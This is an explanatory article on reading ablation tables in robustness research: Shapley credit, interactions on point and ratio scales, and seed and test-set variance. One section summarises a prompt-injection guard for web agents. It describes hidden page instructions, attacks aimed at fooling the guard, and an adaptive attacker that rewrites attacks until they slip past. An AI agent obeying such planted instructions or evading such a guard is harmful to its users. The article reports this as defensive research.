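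Three components can be added in six orders. The table below lists the step for each component in every order.

| Order of adding | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B, A, C | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B, C, A | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C, A, B | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.33 |

Some of these steps are the same comparison counted twice. A comes first in two orders and last in two others, so the formula for A reduces to four comparisons:

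$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(51-48) + \tfrac{1}{6}(51.5-51) + \tfrac{1}{6}(52.5-49) + \tfrac{1}{3}(53-52.5) = 1.83$$

The measures then compare as follows.

| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Add-one-in effect | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Shapley value | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.33 | 5 |

C ranks first by its leave-one-out effect and last by the other two measures. A reader who saw only the leave-one-out table might conclude that C is three times as important as A, or the opposite if they saw only a table of single additions.

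The full method gains 5 points over the baseline, but the add-one-in effects sum to 7 and the leave-one-out effects sum to 2.5. The sums differ because A and B share part of the gain. The add-one-in effects count the shared gain twice, while the leave-one-out effects omit it because either component still supplies it when the other is removed. The Shapley value splits it evenly between A and B.

If two components are perfect substitutes, the leave-one-out effect of each is zero, even when removing both would badly hurt the model's performance. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes this point about the internal parts of a language model. *ModelLens* (2026) reports a milder case in a system that recommends AI models for a given task. A model's name and its written description each help the system considerably alone, but much less when the other is present.

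With only two components, the Shapley value is the average of the leave-one-out and add-one-in effects. With three or more, it also depends on the component's effect when only some of the others are present. Averaging the two effects here would give 1.75 for A and 1.25 for C, which is close to their Shapley values, but the error can be much larger in other cases.

### Who gets the credit in a cumulative table

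If A, B and C were added in that order, the table would show a gain of 3 points for A and only 0.5 for B, and the paper could describe A as the core of the method and B as a refinement. Adding B before A would reverse these descriptions, even though exchanging A and B in any combination leaves the score unchanged.

A component does not always contribute the most when it is added first or the least when it is added last. A contributes the most, 3.5 points, when it follows C.

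The published scores for DiffuseDef under TextFooler are enough to build two cumulative tables that both start with adversarial training, at 54.7%. In the first, denoising comes next and adds 9.5 points, then ensembling adds 20.3. In the second, ensembling comes next and adds 2.4 points, then denoising adds 27.4. Denoising therefore adds less than half as much as ensembling in the first table and about eleven times as much in the second.

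A recent cumulative table comes from work on web agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on websites. Attackers can hide instructions in a page to make the agent do something else, a technique called prompt injection. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, trained a guard model that inspects a page's text and a screenshot and flags such instructions. They built it from four kinds of training:

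- **Native data** comes from simulated platforms, such as email and social media, with attacks written into messages and posts.
- **Overlay data** comes from real webpages to which the researchers added attacks, for example as pop-ups or banners.
- **Guard-targeted training** uses attacks on the guard itself, such as text declaring that the page is harmless.
- **Adaptive training** uses a second model that rewrites attacks until they get past the guard, which then trains on the successful ones.

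The table covers the smaller of the paper's two guards, which has 0.8 billion parameters. The first five columns show recall on five benchmarks, which is the percentage of malicious pages that the guard flags. The sixth shows average recall when the page's text and screenshot also contain an attack on the guard. The last shows the percentage of samples on which an adaptive attacker succeeds within ten tries, so lower is better. The top row is for the model before any of this training and comes from the paper's main results.

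| Training | WARD-Test | Popup | EIA | VPI | WASP | Guard attacked | Adaptive attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.67 | 74.31 | 78.71 | 67.65 | 85.71 | – | – |
| Native only | 95.33 | 81.17 | 87.84 | 99.35 | 100 | – | – |
| Overlay only | 86.40 | 100 | 100 | 76.47 | 100 | – | – |
| Native + overlay | 98.80 | 99.74 | 100 | 98.69 | 100 | 65.83 | – |
| + guard-targeted | 99.33 | 100 | 100 | 99.35 | 100 | 100 | 28.75 |
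| + adaptive | 99.60 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5.62 |

Cao and colleagues also tested native and overlay data separately, so a reader can calculate each one's contribution in either order. On WARD-Test, adding native data first gains 21.66 points, and adding overlay data then gains another 3.47. In the other order, overlay data gains 12.73 points and native data 12.40. Depending on the order, native data looks either six times as valuable as overlay data or about equally valuable. The Shapley values, which average the two orders, are 17.03 for native data and 8.10 for overlay data. The gain from whichever data comes first probably also includes the effect of teaching a general-purpose model the task and how to format its answers.

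A component's contribution also depends on the benchmark. On Popup, where every attack is a pop-up, adding native data to overlay data lowers recall by 0.26 points. On VPI, which includes attacks in messages and emails, adding overlay data to native data lowers recall by 0.66 points.

Cao and colleagues conclude that each stage contributes and "is necessary for achieving robust performance". Testing whether a stage is necessary requires its leave-one-out effect, which is the change in results when only that stage is removed from the full method. The table gives this effect only for adaptive training, because that stage comes last. Leaving it out raises the adaptive attacker's success rate from 5.62% to 28.75%, and from 3.12% to 21.88% for the larger guard. This is good evidence that the full method needs adaptive training.

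No row has adaptive training without guard-targeted training. The rise from 65.83% to 100% came from adding guard-targeted training to native and overlay data, but adding adaptive training instead might have produced some of the same gain. That seems unlikely, since the attacking model is instructed not to mention the detector, but confirming it would require the missing row. The table also has no adaptive-attack result for native and overlay data alone, so it doesn't show how much guard-targeted training helped against the adaptive attacker.

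Authors can also change the order in which they add components from one table to the next. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, designed printed patterns that surround an object, such as a traffic sign, and help a classifier recognise it. They studied two additional loss terms, one for local patterns and one for global correlations. For patches designed with four models, they added the local term first. Accuracy under image corruptions such as fog rose by 9.48 points with the local term and by another 4.83 with the global one. For patches designed with one model and tested on others, they added the global term first. On the network VGG-16, accuracy under corruptions rose by 6.52 points with the global term and by another 12.34 with the local one. On another network, MobileNet-V3, the global term again came first but added only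 2.88 points. Because the patches and the tested networks also differ between the tables, comparing the tables cannot show how much the order matters.

### Choosing a measure

The second premise holds in a narrow sense, because if the rows are otherwise comparable, the drop in score when a component is removed measures what that component adds to the full method. Whether that is the right number to use depends on what the reader is deciding.

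Someone who already uses the full method and wants to simplify it needs the leave-one-out effect. In the invented example, dropping A lowers the score by half a point, which may be acceptable for a simpler program. But the figure covers only one removal. Although A and B each have a leave-one-out effect of 0.5, dropping both lowers the score by 4 points, to 49%, because only C remains. Once A is gone, B's leave-one-out effect rises from 0.5 to 3.5, so the original removal table no longer applies.

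Someone adding one component to a plain model needs the add-one-in effect, which favours A or B. That effect doesn't show which two components to add. A and B have the largest add-one-in effects, but together they reach 51.5%, the worst of the three pairs, while either of them with C reaches 52.5%. Few practitioners start from a plain model. If a model already has C, the relevant effect of adding A is the change from C to A+C, which appears in neither a removal table nor a table of single additions.

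The Shapley value is suited to dividing credit, for example when authors want to say how much of a 5-point gain comes from each component. Computing it exactly requires training all $2^n$ combinations of components, which is 8 for three components and 128 for seven, whereas a removal table needs only $n+1$ versions. When there are too many combinations, Moehle and colleagues suggest randomly sampling some of the orders in which components can be added. A small sample can divide credit unfairly, though. Using only the orders A, B, C and C, B, A would give A 1.75 points and B 2, although A and B are interchangeable.

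Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) raise a more basic objection to the Shapley value in *Feature Importance*, a study of how to measure the importance of input variables in statistical models. The Shapley value averages over all the smaller models built from subsets of the variables. Most of these predict badly, and Verdinelli and Wasserman ask why anyone should care how a variable behaves in them. They also find the resulting number hard to interpret, whereas the leave-one-out effect is the increase in prediction error when the variable is removed. They recommend a slightly modified version of leave-one-out, but acknowledge that it can make an important variable look irrelevant if another variable carries the same information.

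Their point about interpretation applies to the invented example, where adding A changes the score by 0.5, 3 or 3.5 points, but never by 1.83, depending on which components are already present.

Liu (2026) provides real data on the objection in *More Is Not Always Better*, which tests all 32 combinations of five additions to a language-model agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each addition is a block of instructions in the prompt, so no combination required training. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and measure how well the words of each answer match the correct answer, from 0 to 1. Liu reports the Shapley values, and the other two columns are calculated from Liu's published scores.

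| Component | Add-one-in effect | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.237 | 0.183 | 0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| Reflection | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Memory | 0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 |

Memory helps the bare model and appears to harm the full agent, but these figures come from a single seed. When Liu repeated selected combinations with ten seeds, the full agent averaged 0.177 and the version without memory 0.170, so removing memory lowered the score slightly. The Shapley value can differ widely from the other two measures. For structured reasoning it is below both, partly because adding structured reasoning to tool use alone lowers the score from 0.284 to 0.217.

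The instructions for tool use also contain the command for submitting an answer. All 16 combinations without them score below 0.1, and nobody would use such an agent. But these combinations carry half the weight in memory's Shapley value, because tool use comes after memory in half of all orders. Averaging only over the orders in which tool use comes first changes memory's value from −0.016 to −0.044.

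In image classification, a network without adversarial training usually has almost no robust accuracy. If adversarial training is treated as one component among several, half of the average used to calculate each other component's Shapley value comes from versions that offer no defence. Researchers can avoid this by making plain adversarial training the baseline, so that every combination in the average includes it.

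## When components count as complementary

The third premise is that if every removal lowers the score, the components are complementary. Authors seldom define "complementary". In the weakest sense, each component still improves the method when all the others are in place, so every leave-one-out effect is positive. In a stronger sense, the components together improve the score by at least the sum of what each adds alone. Other authors mean that the components work through different mechanisms, so that one makes up for weaknesses another leaves untouched.

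Leaving aside settings and chance variation, a drop in every row of a removal table shows that each component helps when added to the others. It doesn't show how much each component gains alone, or why it works. Papers often use wording that suggests more. For example, *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* credits two components with robustness that neither can reach in isolation. This only requires the pair to beat each component alone, which with two components is the same as a drop in both removal rows. The pair's gain doesn't have to exceed the sum of the separate gains, though the wording suggests that it does.

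### Interaction and the missing baseline

The interaction between two components A and B is their joint gain minus their separate gains:

$$I = \big[v(AB) - v(\varnothing)\big] - \big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] - \big[v(B) - v(\varnothing)\big] = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

If $I$ is negative, the gains overlap. If it is zero, they simply add up, and if it is positive, the pair gains more than the sum. Regrouping the terms gives

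$$I = \big[v(AB) - v(B)\big] - \big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big]$$

which is A's leave-one-out effect minus its add-one-in effect. The same holds for B.

A removal table for two components, A and B, gives three scores, but the interaction formula also uses a fourth, the baseline score $v(\varnothing)$ with neither component. Suppose the full method scores 54% and removing either component lowers the score to 53%. Removing A leaves only B, and removing B leaves only A, so each component alone scores 53%. The interaction is then $54 - 53 - 53 + v(\varnothing)$, or the baseline score minus 52.

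| Baseline | Gain from A alone | Gain from B alone | Joint gain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 5 | 5 | 6 | −4 |
| 52 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 53 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 54.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +2.5 |

All four cases have the same removal table, with a drop of one point in each row. With a baseline of 48%, either component alone provides nearly all of the combined gain, and adding the other helps little. With a baseline of 52%, the components' separate gains sum exactly to the combined gain. With a baseline of 53%, neither component helps unless the other is present.

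In the last case, the full method is worse than plain training. Each removal still lowers the score, but a leave-one-out effect compares the full method only with versions that lack one component. This case also has the largest interaction of the four, so a positive interaction alone does not make a method worth using. It means only that the components do better together than their separate effects would predict.

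For two components, adding the baseline row is enough to determine whether they are complementary, because the table then contains every combination. This requires at most one more training run, and authors have often already trained the baseline for their main results.

The interaction does not show whether the components work by different mechanisms. In DiffuseDef, adversarial training has a leave-one-out effect of 4.2 points under TextFooler and an add-one-in effect of 44.5. Its interaction with denoising and ensembling, treated as one component, is therefore −40.3 points. Adversarial training and these test-time steps largely protect the same texts, even though they work in different ways.

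Two components can also have a positive interaction while working by the same mechanism. For example, two kinds of data augmentation might each be too weak to stop robust overfitting but strong enough when combined. Epidemiologists, who study how two causes of a disease combine, have long treated interaction and mechanism as separate questions. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for reporting such studies, warns that neither of the two usual models for joint effects points "to a particular biologic mechanism". Showing that two components work by different mechanisms requires other kinds of measurement.

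### Three or more components

With three components, a removal table and a baseline cover five of the eight combinations, leaving out A alone, B alone and C alone. Suppose the full method scores 54%, each removal 53% and the baseline 48%, and the three single components all have the same score. The joint gain is then 6 points.

| Score of each component alone | Sum of separate gains | Interaction of A and B without C | Interaction of A and B with C |
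|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | +5 | −4 |
| 50.5 | 7.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 52.5 | 13.5 | −4 | +0.5 |

The rows shown in the table are identical in all three cases. In one, no component works alone but any two work together, so the joint gain far exceeds the sum of the separate gains. In another, each component alone achieves three quarters of the joint gain. The interaction of A and B can also change sign when C is present, so with three components, asking whether A and B overlap makes sense only if we specify what else the method contains.

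The five scores do allow one check, which is to compare the sum of the leave-one-out effects with the joint gain. If no two components overlapped in any combination, each would add at least as much when added last as when added earlier, so the sum would be at least as large as the joint gain. Here the sum is 3 points and the joint gain is 6, so there must be overlap somewhere, as there is in every row of the table. By the same argument, a sum above the joint gain means at least one interaction is positive.

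DiffuseDef's leave-one-out effects under TextFooler sum to 51.9 points, against a joint gain of 74.3, so some of its components overlap. But denoising and ensembling reinforce each other. On top of adversarial training, denoising adds 9.5 points without ensembling and 27.4 with it, an interaction of +17.9 points. The interaction is +18.3 under TextBugger and +26.6 under BERT-Attack, probably because averaging the noisy copies helps little until denoising has cleaned each one. The published scores support a stronger claim about this pair than the removal table does, but only with adversarial training in place, because the paper has no scores for denoising alone or ensembling alone on an undefended classifier.

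### Weight averaging and data augmentation

Strong data augmentation looked useless until Rebuffi and colleagues combined it with weight averaging, which makes the pair a real example of positive interaction. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and tested it with AutoAttack and one other attack. "Cropping" in the table refers to the routine augmentation.

| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain from averaging |
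|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27 | 49.74 | 7.47 |
| Cropping | 53.66 | 54.44 | 0.78 |
| CutMix | 52.53 | 57.50 | 4.97 |

Replacing cropping with CutMix lowers robust accuracy by 1.13 points without averaging but raises it by 3.06 points with averaging. The interaction is the difference between these effects, +4.19 points. A researcher who tested one change at a time against the usual recipe would have kept averaging for its 0.78-point gain, discarded CutMix, and missed the best combination.

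Two of the scores need some caution. Rebuffi and colleagues do not print the 52.53% for CutMix without averaging. It follows from their remark that an ensemble of two CutMix models reached 56.35%, 3.82 points better than one model. That model must have been unaveraged, since averaged ones score 57.50%. The 53.66% for cropping without averaging comes from a figure caption, but the legend of another figure in the same paper gives the same number for a model with averaging. The interaction is still safely positive, since it would turn negative only if the true cropping score were below 49.47%. If cropping and CutMix scored the same without averaging, the interaction would still be 3.06 points.

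The size of the interaction may depend partly on the settings. An averaging rate of 99.9% was the best tested for CutMix, but cropping did best at 99.25%. Cropping with averaging can therefore score higher than 54.44%, and any gain from retuning it would reduce the interaction by the same amount.

Rebuffi and colleagues explain why CutMix and weight averaging are complementary even though both counter robust overfitting: CutMix provides varied snapshots to average without the damage from overfitting. With cropping, the average includes more and more overfitted weights. With CutMix, robust accuracy stays level while the model keeps changing. Three snapshots from one run, all with about 53% robust accuracy, each made on average 888 errors in 10,000 test images that the other two did not make. Averaging the weights of such snapshots works much like taking a vote among several equally good models.

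Other augmentations fit this account. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports that averaging adds up to 5.79 points with MixUp, which prevents robust overfitting, but only 2.05 with Cutout, which doesn't.

Whether weight averaging complements data augmentation depends as much on the baseline as on the components chosen. Against a baseline with no augmentation, cropping and averaging overlap heavily, with an interaction of −6.69 points. Even CutMix and averaging overlap against that baseline, by 2.50 points, because averaging adds 7.47 points to a network trained on unaltered images but only 4.97 to one trained with CutMix. Cropping is the more sensible baseline because almost everyone already uses it, but if an author writes only "without augmentation", readers can't tell which interaction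 the table contains.

### Overlap under the name of complementarity

The same group also uses "complementary" for pairs whose gains overlap. RandAugment applies randomly chosen image operations, such as rotations and contrast changes. Rebuffi and colleagues removed three operations that hurt robustness and combined the rest with CutMix, using weight averaging throughout. Cropping scored 54.44%, RandAugment 56.51%, CutMix 57.50% and the combination 58.09%. They call RandAugment complementary to methods such as CutMix because it adds 0.59 points to CutMix alone. But the separate gains over cropping sum to 5.13 points and the joint gain is 3.65, so the interaction is −1.48 points. The 0.59 points also include any gain from searching again through twelve RandAugment settings for the combination.

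In the earlier version of the work, Rebuffi and colleagues paired CutMix with a million images from a generative model trained only on the original training set. They describe the two as complementary, and their tables include all four combinations for several datasets and networks. The last column below applies the formula to their scores. "Per pixel" and "total" are the two ways of limiting the attacker's change to an image.

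| Data and limit | Network | Neither | CutMix | Generated images | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, per pixel | WRN-28-10 | 54.44 | 57.50 | 60.73 | 60.73 | −3.06 |
| CIFAR-10, per pixel | WRN-70-16 | 57.14 | 60.07 | 63.58 | 64.20 | −2.31 |
| CIFAR-10, total | WRN-28-10 | 72.56 | 76.12 | 77.37 | 78.69 | −2.24 |
| CIFAR-10, total | WRN-70-16 | 74.50 | 76.66 | 78.31 | 80.38 | −0.09 |
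| CIFAR-100, per pixel | WRN-28-10 | 28.75 | 30.50 | 31.23 | 32.85 | −0.13 |
| CIFAR-100, per pixel | WRN-70-16 | 30.62 | 33.24 | 33.93 | 35.28 | −1.27 |
| SVHN, per pixel | WRN-28-10 | 56.83 | 57.32 | 60.90 | 61.09 | −0.30 |

Each component still helps in six of the seven rows, so the claim usually holds in the weak sense. It fails in the first row, where CutMix adds nothing to generated images. The interaction is never positive. At one extreme it cancels CutMix's entire gain, and at the other the two gains add almost perfectly. Rebuffi and colleagues note that the combination is most useful with a larger network. The overlap shrinks with the larger network on CIFAR-10 but grows on CIFAR-100.

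The versions with generated images also trained for 800 epochs instead of 400, so part of the gain attributed to the images may come from the longer schedule. The schedule also affects the measured interaction between CutMix and the images if CutMix helps more or less in a longer run.

Rebuffi and colleagues also have some evidence that the two methods do different things. They compared each new image with its closest match among the training images, the test images and the other new images. The closest match was a training image for 84% of the CutMix images but only 22% of the generated images, so the generated images are much less like copies of the training data. Even so, in several rows, most of CutMix's gain disappears when generated images are also used.

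Pang and colleagues were more guarded about their own combinations, writing that the improvements are "not ideally additive". Readers can check this for label smoothing and the Softplus activation function in WideResNet-34-10 using four scores from two of the paper's tables. The paper does not calculate the interaction. The calculation below uses the rows with a weight decay of 0.0005 and otherwise equal settings. The first column gives the smoothing strength.

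| Smoothing | Attack | Neither | Smoothing only | Softplus only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | PGD-10 | 56.60 | 56.88 | 56.44 | 57.22 | +0.50 |
| 0.1 | AutoAttack | 52.19 | 52.74 | 52.70 | 53.01 | −0.24 |
| 0.2 | PGD-10 | 56.60 | 57.31 | 56.44 | 56.55 | −0.60 |
| 0.2 | AutoAttack | 52.19 | 53.00 | 52.70 | 52.91 | −0.60 |

With smoothing at 0.1, removing either component lowers the score under both attacks, by 0.27 to 0.78 points, so a removal table would look equally favourable for both. But the combination gains more than the sum of the individual gains under PGD-10 and less under AutoAttack, mainly because Softplus alone lowers the PGD-10 score and raises the AutoAttack score. With smoothing at 0.2, even the weak claim that the combination beats each component alone would fail, since smoothing alone scores higher under both attacks. Interactions this small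 may well be due to chance, but in this example changing the attack or the smoothing value is enough to change the verdict.

### A gain beyond the sum

Few robustness papers claim outright that two components gain more together than separately. *NEO-KD* (2023) does, and it reports the scores needed to check the claim. It studies multi-exit networks, which can give an answer at several depths so that a device short of time or power can stop early. Because the exits share most of their weights, an attack on one tends to fool the others too.

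The method adds two kinds of self-distillation to adversarial training. Neighbour distillation trains each exit's prediction on an attacked image to match the average of its own and the adjacent exits' predictions on the unaltered image. Orthogonal distillation gives each exit a separate target, which keeps the exit's probabilities for the correct class and a random share of the wrong classes. No two exits share a wrong class. On CIFAR-10, each of the three exits gets three of the nine wrong classes. Orthogonal distillation is meant to make the exits err in different ways, so that an attack on one transfers less easily to the others.

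The attack in the table raises the average loss of all three exits. The last row follows from the formula.

| Version | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.00 | 41.42 | 40.70 | 40.04 |
| Neighbour distillation | 40.01 | 42.67 | 40.23 | 40.97 |
| Orthogonal distillation | 37.26 | 41.10 | 38.68 | 39.01 |
| Both | 41.67 | 45.38 | 45.54 | 44.20 |
| Interaction | +2.40 | +3.03 | +7.33 | +4.26 |

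On average, neighbour distillation alone gains 0.93 points and orthogonal distillation alone loses 1.03. These changes sum to a loss of 0.10 points, but the combination gains 4.16. The claim of a gain "beyond the sum" is therefore correct for these scores, and the combined change exceeds the sum of the separate changes at every exit. At the third exit, each component lowers the score on its own, but together they raise it by 4.84 points.

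Removing neighbour distillation from the full method lowers the score by 5.19 points, and removing orthogonal distillation lowers it by 3.23. A table with only those two drops would look much like one for two components that each work well alone. The baseline shows that orthogonal distillation is harmful without neighbour distillation, which matters to anyone thinking of adding it to a different method. It may be harmful alone because its targets discard most of the information about the wrong classes, some of which neighbour distillation restores.

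The evidence for the effect is narrow, because *NEO-KD* has scores for all four combinations on only one dataset and under one attack. Under a different attack on the same dataset, which picks the most damaging of several single-exit attacks, the joint gain is 2.39 points, but the paper has no scores for the separate components. The gain also depends on a detail of neighbour distillation. The score was 40.49% when each exit learned only from its own answer, and 40.06% when it learned from the average of all three exits. The middle exit's neighbourhood already includes all three exits, so using the overall average changes the target only for the first and last. It is surprising that this change removes nearly the whole gain, and the experiment would be worth repeating before building on the result.

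### Percentage points and ratios

All the interactions so far are in percentage points, and a different scale can change the conclusion. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of images against the baseline, on 10% with either component alone and on 5% with both. In percentage points, each component alone gains 10 and the two together gain 15, so their gains overlap by 5 points. On a ratio scale, the two components are independent, because each halves the attack's success rate whether or not the other is present.

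Epidemiologists face the same choice when two causes raise the risk of a disease. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives an example from lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.95% for those who only smoked, 0.67% for those only exposed to asbestos, and 4.50% for those with both exposures. Adding the two separate increases to the baseline risk predicts 1.51% for the last group, while multiplying the baseline by the two risk ratios predicts about 5.8%. The observed risk lies between these predictions, so the combined effect is more than additive but less than multiplicative.

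Two components that both have an effect cannot be free of interaction on both scales. Write $r$ for the attacker's success rate. No interaction in points means $r_{AB} = r_A + r_B - r_\varnothing$, and none in ratios means $r_{AB} = r_A r_B / r_\varnothing$. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

$$(r_A - r_\varnothing)(r_B - r_\varnothing) = 0$$

so at least one component must have no effect alone. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding an interaction on some scale is of little interest in itself, and that researchers should normally report both scales.

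The difference between measuring in points and measuring in ratios is largest when scores approach their ceiling. On its own test set, the web-agent guard WARD flagged 73.67% of malicious pages before training, 95.33% with native data, 86.40% with overlay data and 98.80% with both. The interaction is −9.26 points, but an interaction of zero would have required the guard to flag 108% of the pages. In ratios, native data reduces the share of missed pages to 18% of its original value, and overlay data reduces it to 52%. If the two effects were independent, the guard would miss 2.4% of pages with both, but it misses only 1.2%. The two kinds of data therefore overlap when measured in points, but do better than independence when measured in ratios.

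Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is usually far from any ceiling, so the choice of scale matters less there. With ratios of error rates instead of percentage points, CutMix and weight averaging together still gain more than expected, and RandAugment and CutMix still overlap. An interaction close to zero can change sign with the scale. CutMix and generated images have an interaction of −0.09 points in the fourth row of the earlier table, but in ratios they do slightly better than independence.

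The better scale depends on the use. VanderWeele and Knol favour differences for public health decisions, because a difference shows how many more people a treatment would help. In one of their examples, a drug raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 10% in another. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, but a hundred doses cure three more people in the first and six more in the second. Similarly, a difference in percentage points shows how many more images, texts or web pages a defence saves out of every hundred.

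Ratios are more natural when an attack has to pass several stages. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, argues for multiplication when an early risk creates a vulnerable group and later factors act within it. Similarly, an attacker may have to get past a detector and then fool the classifier behind it. If the two barriers are independent, their failure rates multiply. Two regularisers in the same training run don't form such a sequence, so there is no particular reason to use ratios for them.

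A positive interaction in percentage points can also reveal cases in which an outcome occurs only if both causes are present, as VanderWeele and Knol describe for patients. Suppose that adding A or B to the baseline never causes an error on an attacked image that the baseline classifies correctly. The images that survive the attack with A alone or B alone then make up at most $v(A) + v(B) - v(\varnothing)$. If the full method scores higher than that, some images survive only when both components are present. Epidemiologists have to infer such cases because they can't observe the same person with and without asbestos exposure, but robustness researchers can test all four models on the same images and count them. They would need several runs of each version, since even snapshots from a single run disagree on hundreds of images.

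Some interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves the ranking of scores. *Annual Research Review* gives the general case, in which a factor raises the risk in one group and lowers it in another. For example, orthogonal distillation lowers the score when used alone but raises it when combined with neighbour distillation. Similarly, CutMix hurts without weight averaging and helps with it. Such reversals are the strongest evidence that two components depend on each other. A removal table cannot show them, because it never tests a component without its partners.

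The weak claim that each component still helps does not depend on the scale, because if removing a component lowers the score in points, it also lowers it as a ratio. A claim that the gains add up, or that the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate ones, needs a stated scale and all the scores behind it. For epidemiological studies, *STROBE* recommends a table layout that shows the separate and joint effects side by side, so that readers can work out the interaction on whichever scale they need.

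## Telling a real drop from chance variation

The fourth premise is that the drops in a removal table are larger than chance would produce. Robust accuracy scores vary by chance for several reasons. The test images are a sample, and a different sample would give a different score. The random seed affects training and, to a lesser degree, the attack. Robust accuracy also rises and falls during training, so the score depends on the choice of checkpoint.

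The standard deviation measures how widely repeated scores scatter. The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, such as an average or a difference between two scores. By convention, a difference counts as real if it exceeds about two standard errors, because chance alone produces a difference that large only about 5% of the time.

### The finite test set

Suppose a model would classify a share $p$ of all possible attacked images correctly, and researchers test it on $m$ of them. The standard error of the score is

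$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

For a robust accuracy of 53% on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the standard error is 0.50 points. The squared errors of two independent scores add up, so their difference has a standard error of 0.71 points, and a drop would have to exceed about 1.4 points, or two standard errors, to count as real. On 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.6 points for one score and 2.2 for a difference.

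*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) tested this formula on three ordinary classification tasks by repeatedly resampling the data and retraining. The observed scatter matched the formula well. Across all five of the paper's tasks, resampling the data was the largest source of variation. Changing the random initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance.

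The formula also applies to DiffuseDef, whose scores are averages over five seeds on 1,000 texts. If all five runs used the same texts, averaging reduced the variation from training but did not enlarge the sample of texts. In that case, the 4.2-point drop from removing adversarial training has a standard error of at most 1.7 points if the two scores are treated as independent. The drop passes the usual threshold, but by less than it would if each run had used different texts.

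### Comparing rows image by image

Treating two rows as independent wastes information, because both models face the same images. A sample with many hard images lowers both scores and leaves the difference nearly unchanged. Only the images on which the two models disagree matter. Let $b$ be the number that only the full method classifies correctly, and $c$ the number that only the reduced version does. The drop is $(b-c)/m$, and its standard error is approximately

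$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{m}$$

Suppose 8% of 10,000 images change outcome, $b$ in one direction and $c$ in the other. Then $b+c$ is 800, and the standard error of the drop is 0.28 points, instead of the 0.71 points for independent scores. McNemar's test divides the drop by its paired standard error, which gives $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$. A drop of 0.90 points could come from 445 images changing in one direction and 355 in the other. That drop is 3.2 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about once in 700 comparisons. If the scores were treated as independent, the same drop would be only 1.3 standard errors.

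The advantage shrinks as the models disagree more. On average, each of the three CutMix snapshots of Rebuffi and colleagues misclassified 888 images that the other two got right, so any two of them disagree on about 1,800 images or more. That raises the standard error to at least 0.42 points, even though the snapshots come from a single training run. If two models with 53% accuracy made unrelated errors, they would disagree on about half the images, and the standard error would return to 0.71 points. A reader cannot work out $b$ and $c$ from the two accuracies alone, and needs the models or their image-by-image results to run the test.

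McNemar's test compares two trained networks, whereas a removal table is meant to compare two training methods. Testing one network on 10,000 attacked images gives precise information about that network but only one observation of its training method. Treating the images as independent observations of the method is called pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari warns of the same error in simulations of communication networks, where beginners count a million packets from one run as a million independent observations.

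### How much scores differ between seeds

Measuring the variation from training requires several complete runs. The largest set here is in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), for which Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 ten times with extra unlabelled images and ten times without. Pang and colleagues ran their best TRADES setting five times, and *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* lists five runs each for plain adversarial training and self-distillation.

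Three more papers cover less standard training. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) uses a version of CIFAR-100 with far fewer images in some classes than in others. *Robustifying $\ell_\infty$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) proposes SNAP, an addition meant to protect against several kinds of perturbation at once. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four one-step methods of fast adversarial training. The test attacks differ between papers, so only the last column is comparable across rows.

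| Training | Network | Runs | Robust accuracy | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | WRN-28-10 | 10 | 50.80 | 0.23 |
| Plain, extra unlabelled images | WRN-28-10 | 10 | 58.41 | 0.25 |
| Plain | ResNet-18 | 5 | 52.60 | 0.18 |
| Self-distillation | ResNet-18 | 5 | 54.91 | 0.13 |
| TRADES, limit 8/255 | WRN-34-10 | 5 | 53.94 | 0.10 |
| TRADES, limit 0.031 | WRN-34-10 | 5 | 54.28 | 0.24 |
| Unequal classes, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 5 | 22.31 | 0.15 |
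| SNAP, multi-step training | ResNet-18 | 4 | 43.1 | 0.61 |
| SNAP, low-cost training | ResNet-18 | 4 | 39.2 | 0.74 |
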